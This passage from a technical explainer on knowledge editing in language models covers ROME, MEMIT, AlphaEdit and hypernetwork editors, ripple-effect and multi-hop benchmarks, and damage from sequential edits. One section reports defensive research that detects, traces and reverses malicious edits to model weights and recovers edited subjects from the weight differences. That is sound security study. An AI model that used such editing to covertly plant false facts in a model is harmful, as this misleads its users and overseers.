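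$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W K_1.$$

Each column of $R$ is the difference between the output the matrix should give for one new key and the output it gives now. $C_0$ is the key covariance again, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones.

With one new fact, this update is ROME's update made smaller. Using $C_0 = \text{diag}(4, 1)$ in the two-dimensional example gives

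$$\Delta \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.22 & 0.89 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has the same one-to-four split between the directions. The edited key now returns about $(2.1, 1)$, a little over halfway from $(1, 1)$ to the target of $(3, 1)$. Falling short is the price of disturbing the old keys less. Meng and colleagues think this explains why ROME holds up better than MEMIT on rewordings when there are only a few edits.

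MEMIT also divides the work among layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range where causal tracing suggested that MLPs matter most for recall. It works as follows:

1. For each fact, it searches for a hidden state $z$ at layer 8 that would make the model give the new object. This resembles ROME's search for $v_*$, but the target is the whole hidden state and not one MLP's output.
2. It updates layer 3 for all the facts together, aiming to close one sixth of the gap between the current hidden state at layer 8 and $z$.
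3. It runs the model again, because the change at layer 3 has altered the keys in later layers. It then aims to close one fifth of the remaining gap at layer 4, a quarter at layer 5, and so on until layer 8 takes whatever is left.

If every layer met its target exactly, each would contribute a sixth of the change. Meng and colleagues spread the change this way because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes give more robust edits.

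After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 on efficacy, 88.6 on rewordings and 73.7 on neighbours. The unedited model scored 83.5 on neighbours. The edits took about seven and a half hours in total. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every editing method tested had difficulty changing which sport an athlete plays.

### AlphaEdit: keeping stored keys undisturbed

ROME and MEMIT accept some error on old keys in order to store new ones. *AlphaEdit*, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), is designed to avoid this error by changing the matrix $W$ only in directions orthogonal to the stored keys. If $K_0$ holds a large sample of keys to preserve and the update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so the matrix's output for each of those keys is unchanged.

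To find the unused directions, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ and keep those with eigenvalues close to zero. If these are the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ projects any vector onto the unused directions. They then solve for the best update of the form $\Delta P$. The solution also takes in the keys of earlier edits, $K_p$, so that a new batch does not undo them. Writing $S = K_1K_1^\top + K_pK_p^\top$ for the new and earlier edits together, it is

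$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^\top P \left(SP + I\right)^{-1}.$$

For comparison, MEMIT's update with earlier edits included is

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K_1^\top \left(S + K_0 K_0^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

The projection replaces the covariance term, and the identity matrix $I$ discourages large updates. An editor needs to compute $P$ only once per layer.

In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit could not make the edit at all. Stored keys use both directions, so no unused direction is left and $P$ is zero. Suppose instead that they hardly used the second direction, so that its eigenvalue was 0.001. $P$ would keep only that direction, and the update would be

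$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The common key $(1, 0)$ would return exactly what it did before, while the edited key would return $(2, 1)$, halfway to its target because of the penalty on large updates. *ManiEdit* argues that the hard projection leaves too little room for edits because it rules out every direction above a threshold. It returns to a weighted penalty like ROME's for general knowledge and keeps the hard projection only for earlier edits.

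In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat anything below 0.01 as zero. This makes the protection approximate even for the sampled keys, and there is no guarantee for keys outside the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 67.9 on CounterFact's neighbour prompts, compared with 51.6 for MEMIT and 89.5 for the unedited model. An update of this form can't affect a prompt whose keys lie entirely in the protected directions, so the drop from 89.5 means that the neighbour prompts must have used some of the directions that AlphaEdit treated as free.

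Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiments with the original code and got almost the same scores on all three tests for Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. But the edited models generated incoherent text, even when they scored 99 on efficacy. Replacing a faulty text-generation function, which had also affected the unedited models, did not fix this, and the researchers could not tell whether another bug or the editing itself was responsible.

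They also tried newer models. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, where efficacy reached only 45. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, and they suspect that this breaks the method's assumption that a change to $W$ passes straight through. AlphaEdit also seemed to fail on Phi-3, but I would be wary of that result: 

the unedited Phi-3 already scored 46 on efficacy and 54 on neighbours, which is close to random guessing, so the test itself may not have worked on that model.

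All three formulas take the key and the target value as given. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) argues that much of the unwanted damage comes from how these two vectors are chosen. The key for "Chrome" has some components specific to Chrome and others that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. An edit tied to the shared components will affect those other subjects too. SUIT collects keys for 10,000 subjects, finds the directions they have most in common, and removes these from the edited key. It also restricts the change in the hidden state to two directions, one that makes the new answer more likely and one that makes the old answer less likely. The paper reports that using these vectors in AlphaEdit's formula gives much better specificity on Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 without a loss of efficacy.

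### Edits work in one direction

A ROME edit changes the output for any key $k$ by

$$\Lambda \cdot (C^{-1}k_*)^\top k.$$

The second factor is a single number that measures how much $k$ resembles the edited key, after discounting common directions. It is large for the edited subject and should be close to zero for an unrelated one. It may be moderate for a similar subject, which is why an edit risks affecting neighbours.

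Suppose an editor changes the name in (company, chief executive, name). A prompt that mentions the company produces something close to the edited key, so the model outputs the new name. A prompt such as "Which company does [new name] run?" gets its key from the person's name, so the edit has almost no effect on the answer. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement starting from Seattle need two separate edits. MEMIT has the same limitation. Ordinary training on text has a similar weakness, known as the reversal curse, but in ROME it follows directly from the formula.

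### Edits leave a trace

Every row of a rank-one update is a multiple of the same vector, which is unusual for a change to a large matrix. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used this pattern to look for malicious edits when only the edited model is available. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows of a ROME update pointed in the same direction, which made the rows of the edited matrix much more alike than those of any unedited one. Checking for this similarity did not work on Llama 3, where about half the rows of the update pointed in one direction and half in the opposite one.

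Youssef and colleagues could often work out the new object as well. They made 600 edits, put each edited matrix into the model in turn, and trained the other weights in the same layer so that the model would output the new object in response to a fixed, meaningless input. On new ROME edits, this method recovered the object 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5. They attribute this mainly to the excessive probability that ROME gives the new object.

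To reverse an edit, they used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. ROME's update is strong enough to show up among the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL the largest piece was almost identical in direction to the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Deleting the largest few pieces should then delete the edit. They tested this on 310 edits per model, counting an edit as reversed if the model's next token was the same as before the edit:

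| Model | Pieces deleted | Edits reversed | Edits still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

These are the best results from deleting between 1 and 15 pieces. Someone defending a model wouldn't know the best number in advance, but nearby numbers did about as well. Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. Llama 3 did as well on six general language tasks after the reversal as before it.

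Edits made with other methods are harder to trace and reverse. Reversal worked for at most 55% of MEMIT edits on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. AlphaEdit keeps its changes out of the directions that stored keys use most, and the object-recovery method identified fewer than 3% of its edits. Reversing them required deleting 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3.

Deleting whole pieces also removes any legitimate edits. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead shrink individual entries within the largest pieces. They train the amount of shrinkage so that only the chosen facts revert. In GPT-2 XL models edited with ROME, 74% of the edits they wanted to keep still gave the same output afterwards, compared with 21% when they deleted the pieces. The user must specify which facts to reverse, and the method works only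 when the number of edits is moderate.

The trace is a privacy problem when an edit is meant to remove personal information. The derivation of ROME's update includes the equation $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so the difference between the old weights $W$ and the new weights $W'$ contains the edited subject's key $k_*$. With both sets of weights and a list of candidate names, Sun and colleagues identified more than 99% of the edited subjects in a version of Llama 3 8B. They propose adding decoy subjects to the update to hide the real ones.

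## Which related facts an edit changes

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are designed to change one triple without affecting the rest of a model's knowledge, but some related facts usually should change too. If a footballer joins a foreign club, the player's league changes, and their country of residence probably does as well. The edit request contains only the new club, so researchers ask the edited model about the related facts to see whether they have changed.

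### Six tests of one edit

The ripple effect of an edit can be huge, so Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, asks only about facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
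| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

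The first four tests check for changes, and the last two check facts that should have stayed the same. Both composition tests require chaining two facts, and each step in the chain is called a hop. Compositionality I uses the edited fact in the first hop, going from Prince to Carminowe to Carminowe's profession. Compositionality II uses it in the second hop, going from the record label to Prince to Carminowe, and the question doesn't contain Prince's name.

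Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and wrote logical rules and sentence templates by hand for 54 relations. Some of the edits are real facts that Wikidata had recently gained or changed. The others are false facts that replace an object with another of the same type, so the capital of France might become London. The abstract gives 5,000 edits, but the paper's table of statistics lists only 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false ones about random subjects and 1,000 false ones about popular subjects.

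The evaluation included only edits that worked on their own prompts and questions whose original answers the model knew before the edit. A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to result from a failed edit or missing background knowledge. This filtering also left each model with a different set of questions, so comparisons between models are rough. For GPT-2 XL, 29% of the questions about recent facts remained, while for GPT-3, 94% of those about popular subjects did.

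Editors that change the weights averaged between 38 and 66. Their averages would be lower without subject aliasing, which is close to a simple rewording and on which every score was at least 86.8. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5 on logical generalisation, 37.9 and 37.7 on the two composition tests, and 37.6 on relation specificity. The relation specificity score means that the edited model got most other facts about the same subject wrong, although it had answered all of those questions correctly before. ROME's key identifies only the subject, so every question about Prince retrieves a new value that ROME has tuned to produce one answer.

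Larger models did better after ROME edits. Logical generalisation was much harder for popular subjects than for obscure ones. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 for random subjects and 5.5 for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject.

In-context editing got the best scores overall. It places an instruction to imagine that the new fact is true before the question. It beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion parameters). So these models could work out many consequences of a fact they had just read, including some they missed when the same fact was edited into their weights.

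Cohen and colleagues also read 200 failures for each method on three models. An edit that fails to spread correctly usually still changes the model's answer about the related fact. The model gave its old answer in at most 32% of the failures, and the rest were wrong new answers or abstentions such as "unknown". After ROME edits to LLaMA, 20.5% of the failures were old answers, 45% were abstentions and 34.5% were wrong answers or unrelated text.

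### Questions that chain several facts

*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edits with multi-hop questions, which depend on a chain of facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The main experiment used 3,000 cases with chains of two to four facts, and edited between one and four facts in each chain. It included only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact separately.

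The table shows their results for GPT-J. MEND is an editor based on a second neural network. The last column shows results with chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Editor | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the multi-hop question | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
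| Finetuning one layer | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Chaining facts was already hard for the unedited model, which answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly even though it could recall every fact involved. MEMIT edits made this much worse. The edited model could recall all the separate facts in nine cases out of ten but combine them in fewer than one in ten. The scoring was lenient, since each case had three versions of the question and one correct answer was enough.

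A second set of questions used 1,868 cases based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as new heads of government. Every ROME and MEMIT edit succeeded, but the share of multi-hop questions the model answered correctly fell from 34.3% before editing to 0.3% after either method. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it answered 11.3% correctly after ROME edits and 4.8% after MEMIT edits. After MEND edits, it answered 16.0% correctly without written reasoning and 38.2% with it.

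Zhong and colleagues also built an alternative, MeLLo, that leaves the weights unchanged. It stores each edit as a sentence and has the model split a question into smaller ones. For each smaller question, the model gives a tentative answer, retrieves the most relevant stored edit, and changes its answer if the two conflict. Using GPT-J and storing only one case's edits at a time, MeLLo correctly answered 85.9% of the questions about real changes and 38.9% of those about counterfactual ones.

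### Why a later hop can miss the edit

A transformer runs through its layers in a fixed order, so a fact written at one layer is only useful if the model needs it at that layer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with ROME in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", for example, the model must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then recall that it is in the United Arab Emirates.

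Suppose an edit at layer 5 moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The edit responds to the key for "Burj Khalifa", but the question describes the building without naming it. The last word of the description is "world", and at layer 5 the model may not yet have identified the building. If it does so at layer 10, a vector resembling the right key first appears five layers after the edit. The computation can't return to layer 5, so the model retrieves the country from later layers, which still contain the old answer.

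An edit to the first hop has the opposite problem. If the edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the model needs this information early enough to look up the tower's country afterwards. An edit at layer 20 of GPT-J's 28 layers leaves few layers for that lookup. A 2024 paper by Biran and colleagues found that models identify the intermediate subject in early layers and complete the next step in later ones. Following that paper, He and colleagues call the general problem "hopping too late".

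To test the explanation, they applied ROME at different depths in GPT-J, using 240 questions where the edited fact came first and 359 where it came second. The prompt encouraged the model to answer without writing out its reasoning.

| Layer edited | Edited fact comes first: fact alone | Edited fact comes first: both hops | Edited fact comes second: fact alone | Edited fact comes second: both hops |
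|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

Edits to early layers worked better for the first hop, and edits to late layers worked better for the second. The gain in the last column is small partly because late-layer edits often failed even on a rewording of the edited fact. A rewording can change the words before the subject, and the subject's key depends more on those words in deeper layers. The cosine similarity between keys from the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

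Dividing each two-hop score by the score for the edited fact alone adjusts for this. The ratio rises from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20 when the edited fact comes second, and falls from 31% to 10% when it comes first. This is good evidence that the order of the layers matters, though it comes only from ROME on one model.

Even a well-placed first-hop edit at layer 5 led to the right final answer only 28.3% of the time, so timing doesn't explain every failure. ROME sets its value to make the model output "Eiffel Tower", and this signal can be so strong that the model answers "Eiffel Tower" to a question about a country. When He and colleagues removed the intermediate answer from the model's options, the number of correct answers after edits at layer 5 rose from 85 to 121. Without any edit, it rose only from 121 to 125.

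This may also explain why written reasoning helps. Once the model has written "Burj Khalifa", the name is part of the text, so the next step can begin at the first layer with the right key. Writing the intermediate answer also uses up the signal that would otherwise compete with the final answer.

He and colleagues tried writing the same fact into several layers so that at least one copy would be in the right place. With copies in six layers, accuracy rose to 39.8% when the edited fact came second, but was 23.3% when it came first, lower than with layer 5 alone. Specificity on CounterFact also fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the generated text became much more repetitive.

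AlphaEdit also edits early layers and has the same weakness. In Park and colleagues' test of 100 single edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits, it scored 48.2% on Compositionality I and zero on Compositionality II, where the edited fact comes second. It scored 100% on subject aliasing and preservation, 59.7% on relation specificity and 21.0% on logical generalisation. The low score on Compositionality II fits the timing explanation, but the exact zero may be unreliable. MEMIT and Park and colleagues' own editor, SUIT, also scored zero, although MEMIT had scored 39.1% on the same kind of question in Cohen and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL. The filters may have left few usable questions.

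### Which facts move together

Timing helps explain why chains of facts fail, but it doesn't predict which individual facts will move with an edit. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a predictor in the model's gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list of how much the probability would change if each weight increased slightly. If $q_x$ and $a_x$ are a question and answer about the edited fact, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ a question and answer about a related one, the gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

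$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big).$$

To see why this might work, write the two gradients as $g_x$ and $g_y$. A small training step of size $\eta$ along $g_x$ makes the first answer more probable. Its effect on the second is approximately

$$\Delta P(a_y \mid q_y) \approx \eta\, g_x^\top g_y,$$

which is positive if the gradients point in similar directions and close to zero if they are orthogonal. For a single MLP matrix and one token position, each gradient has the form $u k^\top$, where $k$ is the key and $u$ is the direction in which the matrix's output should move. The product of the two gradients is then

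$$(u_x^\top u_y)(k_x^\top k_y).$$

Two facts change together when they have similar keys and need similar changes in output. Neither condition requires one fact to follow logically from the other.

Qin and colleagues compared gradient similarity with the results of ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2. For facts that should change with the edit, the correlation was as high as 0.85. The points formed two clusters, which they think are probably successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if the correlation within each cluster is weak. They found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same, and they note that they haven't shown that gradient similarity causes a fact to change.

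The paper's failure cases show that gradient similarity has little to do with logic. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar, so an edit to one changed the other. The paper's abstract attributes its failure cases to very low similarity, but similarity was high in the negation cases. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model might also answer "Syria". When this happened, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In a model trained on both Chinese and English, gradients for the same fact in the two languages were nearly orthogonal, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

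Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, counted both kinds of error for five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, the model answered 64.7% correctly before the edit but incorrectly afterwards. This figure was highest for AlphaEdit, at 71.2%, even though AlphaEdit is designed to preserve other facts. This is probably because many of these facts are about the edited subject and so share its key, and AlphaEdit can't protect a key that it also has to edit.

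The 62.5% figure may be too high. In the same paper's main comparison, every editor also received the related facts as separate edits, and AlphaEdit scored about 60 on logical generalisation. It scored 21 in Park and colleagues' test, where it had to infer the related facts from single edits.

Huang and colleagues then looked at how results varied with the keys. Facts that should have stayed the same suffered more when their keys were close to the edited key, and more still when many such facts had keys close together. For facts that should have changed, moderately similar keys went with better results, but very similar keys could make things worse if the facts needed different answers. A short inequality shows why. If an edited matrix $W'$ sends key $k_i$ to value $v_i$ and key $k_j$ to value $v_j$, then

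$$\|v_i - v_j\| \le \|W'\|\,\|k_i - k_j\|,$$

where $\|W'\|$ is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Giving two nearly identical keys very different values therefore requires a matrix with large effects, which will probably disturb other facts.

The editing method JNO chooses the values for an edit and its related facts together. It penalises different values for similar keys, makes smaller changes when a key resembles one that should be left alone, and rejects an edit if the planned values don't produce the right answers. On Llama 3, it rejected 3.7% of requests and scored 72.1 on logical generalisation and 72.4 on relation specificity, compared with 63.1 and 58.7 for the best other editors. However, JNO needs a list of the facts that should change and their new answers before it starts.

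### Training on the consequences

A model can help list the consequences of an edit. Models reason better about a fact in the prompt than about one newly written into their weights, so one can show a model the new fact, ask what follows, and train it on the answers. Akyürek and colleagues developed this idea in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024). In their method, the model generates statements that follow from the new text or contradict it, judges which are likely to be true together, and is then trained on those. The method can only teach consequences that the model generates and judges correctly, and it requires new training text for every fact.

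A hypernetwork avoids that last cost. This is a neural network whose output is a change to the weights of another network. MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains one as follows:

1. It takes a new fact and computes the gradient that ordinary finetuning would use.
2. The hypernetwork converts that gradient into a different update.
3. MEND applies the update to the model and tests the result on a rewording of the fact and on an unrelated question.
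4. It adjusts the hypernetwork to improve the test results, then repeats the process with other facts.

After this training, a new edit needs only the gradient and one pass through the hypernetwork. But MEND rewards the hypernetwork only for correct answers to rewordings, so nothing in its training encourages an edit to change other facts. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, replaced the rewordings with questions about consequences. If $\tilde W$ is the updated model and $(q_i, a_i)$ are $n$ such questions and answers, the new loss is

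$$-\frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, P_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

The second term penalises changes in the model's output on an unrelated question $x_{\text{loc}}$, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. PropMEND also computes its first gradient from every word of a plain sentence, while MEND needs a question and answer.

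Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on RippleEdits with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. (They used 4,686 of the benchmark's edits in all, which fits the abstract's total better than the table's.) They noticed that many questions have an answer that appears in the edit itself. After the edit to Prince, for example, a model that answers "Nicholas Carminowe" to everything passes both Compositionality II and subject aliasing. In their test set, this was true of 1,373 of the 2,959 questions about facts that should change, so they scored the two groups separately:

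| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Finetuning all weights on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Finetuning and MEND taught the model to repeat the new object and almost nothing else. On the harder questions, PropMEND did as well as putting the fact in the prompt, but its score of 22.4% is still low, partly because the model often lacked the background knowledge needed to answer. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues kept the questions that required this missing knowledge, so that every method was tested on the same questions.

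They therefore built a second dataset around things that models know well. Each item introduces a fictional person or company, such as Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, lived in South Korea and retired to China. The model then has to name the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. The hypernetwork trained on 4,000 such items, and the test varied how familiar the rest of each question was. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B:

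| Test questions | No edit | MEMIT | PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 6.8% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 13.9% | 33.3% | 58.6% |
| New entities and relations | 9.1% | 9.6% | 17.7% | 51.9% |

An entity or relation is "new" if it was absent from the hypernetwork's training. An entity is a real person, country or other thing mentioned in the story, and a relation is the property in question, such as currency. PropMEND's accuracy roughly halved when either was new and fell to 17.7% when both were. Accuracy fell much less when the fact was in the prompt. PropMEND seems to have learned mainly how to connect new facts to the kinds of questions it was trained on.

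The gain clearly came from the practice questions. In a version that edited only five layers, replacing these questions with rewordings cut accuracy on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%. When Liu and colleagues increased the training set to 30,000 items and the hypernetwork from 163 million to 3.4 billion parameters, accuracy reached 98.5% on familiar material and about 42% when only the entities or only the relations were new. When both were new, accuracy was 17.8%, practically the same as before. They tested only one edit at a time, and found in a preliminary study that PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse.

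Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) studied size more systematically in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*. They distinguish their task from knowledge editing because they want to teach a model one large, fixed body of facts. Their hypernetwork reads a few facts, usually one relevant and three irrelevant, and produces a small LoRA module for a frozen model. The model then answers questions with one to four hops. The relevant fact is a randomly chosen link in each question's chain of facts, so the model has to combine it with links it may already know.

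The loss fell smoothly as the networks grew. It was proportional to $T^{-0.226}$, where $T$ is the size of the model that answers the questions, and to $d^{-0.096}$, where $d$ is the width of the hypernetwork. Doubling $T$ cut the loss by about 14%, and doubling $d$ cut it by about 6%. On questions from three fields kept out of training (philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering), larger models gained more from the hypernetwork than from LoRA finetuning. The hypernetwork's advantage over full finetuning was negligible on questions in the usual wording and clearer on reworded and multiple-choice questions.

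These results are encouraging for unfamiliar subject matter, but it is unclear how far they concern facts stored in weights. Dhankhar and colleagues say that the model answers without access to the body of facts, but also describe the LoRA modules as depending on facts supplied at inference time. It is also unclear whether hypernetworks can teach a model to combine many new facts. Dhankhar and colleagues leave deeper chains, and questions that need many injected facts at once, to future work.

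### Does a false edit have a right set of consequences?

All these scores depend on each question having one correct answer after the edit, which is doubtful when the edit is false. Qin and colleagues expect DiCaprio to speak Arabic after becoming a Syrian citizen, but a person who changes citizenship doesn't forget English. Cohen and colleagues write that moving Rome from Italy to France would change the language spoken there. It might if Rome had always been French, but if it became French last year, its people would probably still speak Italian. The edit doesn't specify how long Rome has been French.

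Prince's new sibling raises the same difficulty. In the relation-specificity test, Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same. But under one of the benchmark's logical rules, siblings have the same mother, and as Cohen and colleagues word the rule, Prince should acquire Carminowe's mother. Carminowe could equally acquire Prince's mother, or the two could be half-siblings. In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, an edit makes the engineer James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and the model must then name the city where the creator's employer is headquartered. The expected answer is Beijing, because Watt worked at the University of Glasgow and a second edit has moved the university there. A model could reasonably infer instead that anyone who created *WALL-E* worked for Pixar.

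The benchmarks resolve such cases by convention. They change the edited triple, apply a few rules and keep everything else in Wikidata fixed. A model loses points if it reasons differently or abstains. Abstentions made up 71% of the sampled failures when LLaMA had the new fact in its prompt, and some may have been sensible responses to a strange premise.

There are good replies to this objection, though. Real updates have this problem much less, since the question of who is married to the new prime minister has a true answer, yet ROME and MEMIT still answered only 0.3% of Zhong and colleagues' questions about real changes correctly. Facts about Liu and colleagues' fictional people don't contradict anything the model has learned, and MEMIT did little better on them than no edit at all. In-context editing was also scored against the same answer key as ROME and did much better, so models can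 often reach the conventional answer when the fact is in the prompt.

The objection therefore matters most for logical generalisation, where the expected answer often depends on a debatable rule. It matters less for composition, because an edit that changes who Prince's siblings are should also change who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are, unless the edit implies that Prince didn't found it. Low scores on such questions are hard to attribute to differences of interpretation.

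A document can make clear which interpretation is right. For example, a one-sentence news report that DiCaprio had taken Syrian citizenship, still lived in California and was learning Arabic would answer most of the questions above.

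## Many edits and realistic tests

A model in regular use would need new edits whenever facts changed, and each edit would alter weights that earlier edits had already altered. Researchers call this sequential editing. In batch editing, an editor such as MEMIT receives all the facts at once and solves for them together. A thousand edits can ruin a model even if each would do little harm alone, and the usual tests don't detect all of the damage.

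### How small errors add up

As with ROME, each edit adds a rank-one update $\Delta_i = \alpha_i\beta_i^\top$ to the matrix. Here $\alpha_i$ is the vector that the edit adds to the output, and $\beta_i^\top k$ is how strongly a key $k$ triggers the edit. Each key should trigger only its own edit, but in practice it also slightly triggers the others.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, call the resulting interference superimposed noise. For the key $k_e$ of edit $e$, they define it as

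$$\text{noise}_e = \Big\|\sum_i \Delta_i k_e\Big\|^2 - \|\Delta_e k_e\|^2.$$

If $c_i$ is the strength with which $k_e$ triggers edit $i$, this equals the sum of $c_i c_j\,\alpha_i^\top\alpha_j$ over all ordered pairs of edits except edit $e$ paired with itself. So the noise depends on how strongly $k_e$ triggers other edits and on how closely the vectors they add align. Suppose 1,000 other edits each add a vector 1% as long as edit $e$'s own vector. Their sum is about 32% as long as edit $e$'s vector if they are all at right angles to each other, and ten times as long if they all point the same way.

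In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, the noise grew with the number of edits, and edit success fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. AlphaEdit's keys triggered other edits much less than MEMIT's did, but its edits eventually deteriorated too. When the noise gets high, DeltaEdit also makes each new vector orthogonal to the earlier ones. In GPT-2 XL these vectors have 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 of them can be mutually orthogonal.

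Two edits about the same subject should interfere most, because their keys are nearly the same. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested this with sequences of edits in which the first and last concerned either the same subject or different ones. The first edit's score was much lower when the last edit shared its subject. A model would need two edits about the same subject if, for example, a company replaced its chief executive and then moved its headquarters.

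Some of ROME's failures came from a bug in its code. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that certain single edits could make GPT-J collapse at unpredictable points in a sequence of edits, because the code used two versions of the key in the same formula. Using one version throughout preserved edit performance much better. The near-random scores that Meng and colleagues reported after 10,000 ROME edits may be partly due to this bug, although the corrected version also fails in the tests below.

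Sequential edits also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes this to a gradual distortion of the directions along which a weight matrix acts most strongly. *Moir* attributes it to the text that editing methods use to decide which keys to protect. That text is normally Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code, so an update can disturb directions that the model needs for both.

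With Moir, the model writes this text itself, starting each sample from one random token because the usual beginning-of-text marker produced too many chat replies like "Certainly!" After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in batch mode, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, when AlphaEdit used this text and 10.9% when it used Wikipedia. After 5,000 sequential edits, the scores were 56.6% and 0.2%. Moir therefore helped in both settings, but sequential edits did more harm than four times as many batch edits.

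A test on OLMo 2, whose pretraining data is public, supports the diagnosis. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, protecting keys drawn from the pretraining mixture instead of Wikipedia raised the GSM8K score from 35.2% to 48.5%, but made the edits slightly less effective.

### Representation shattering

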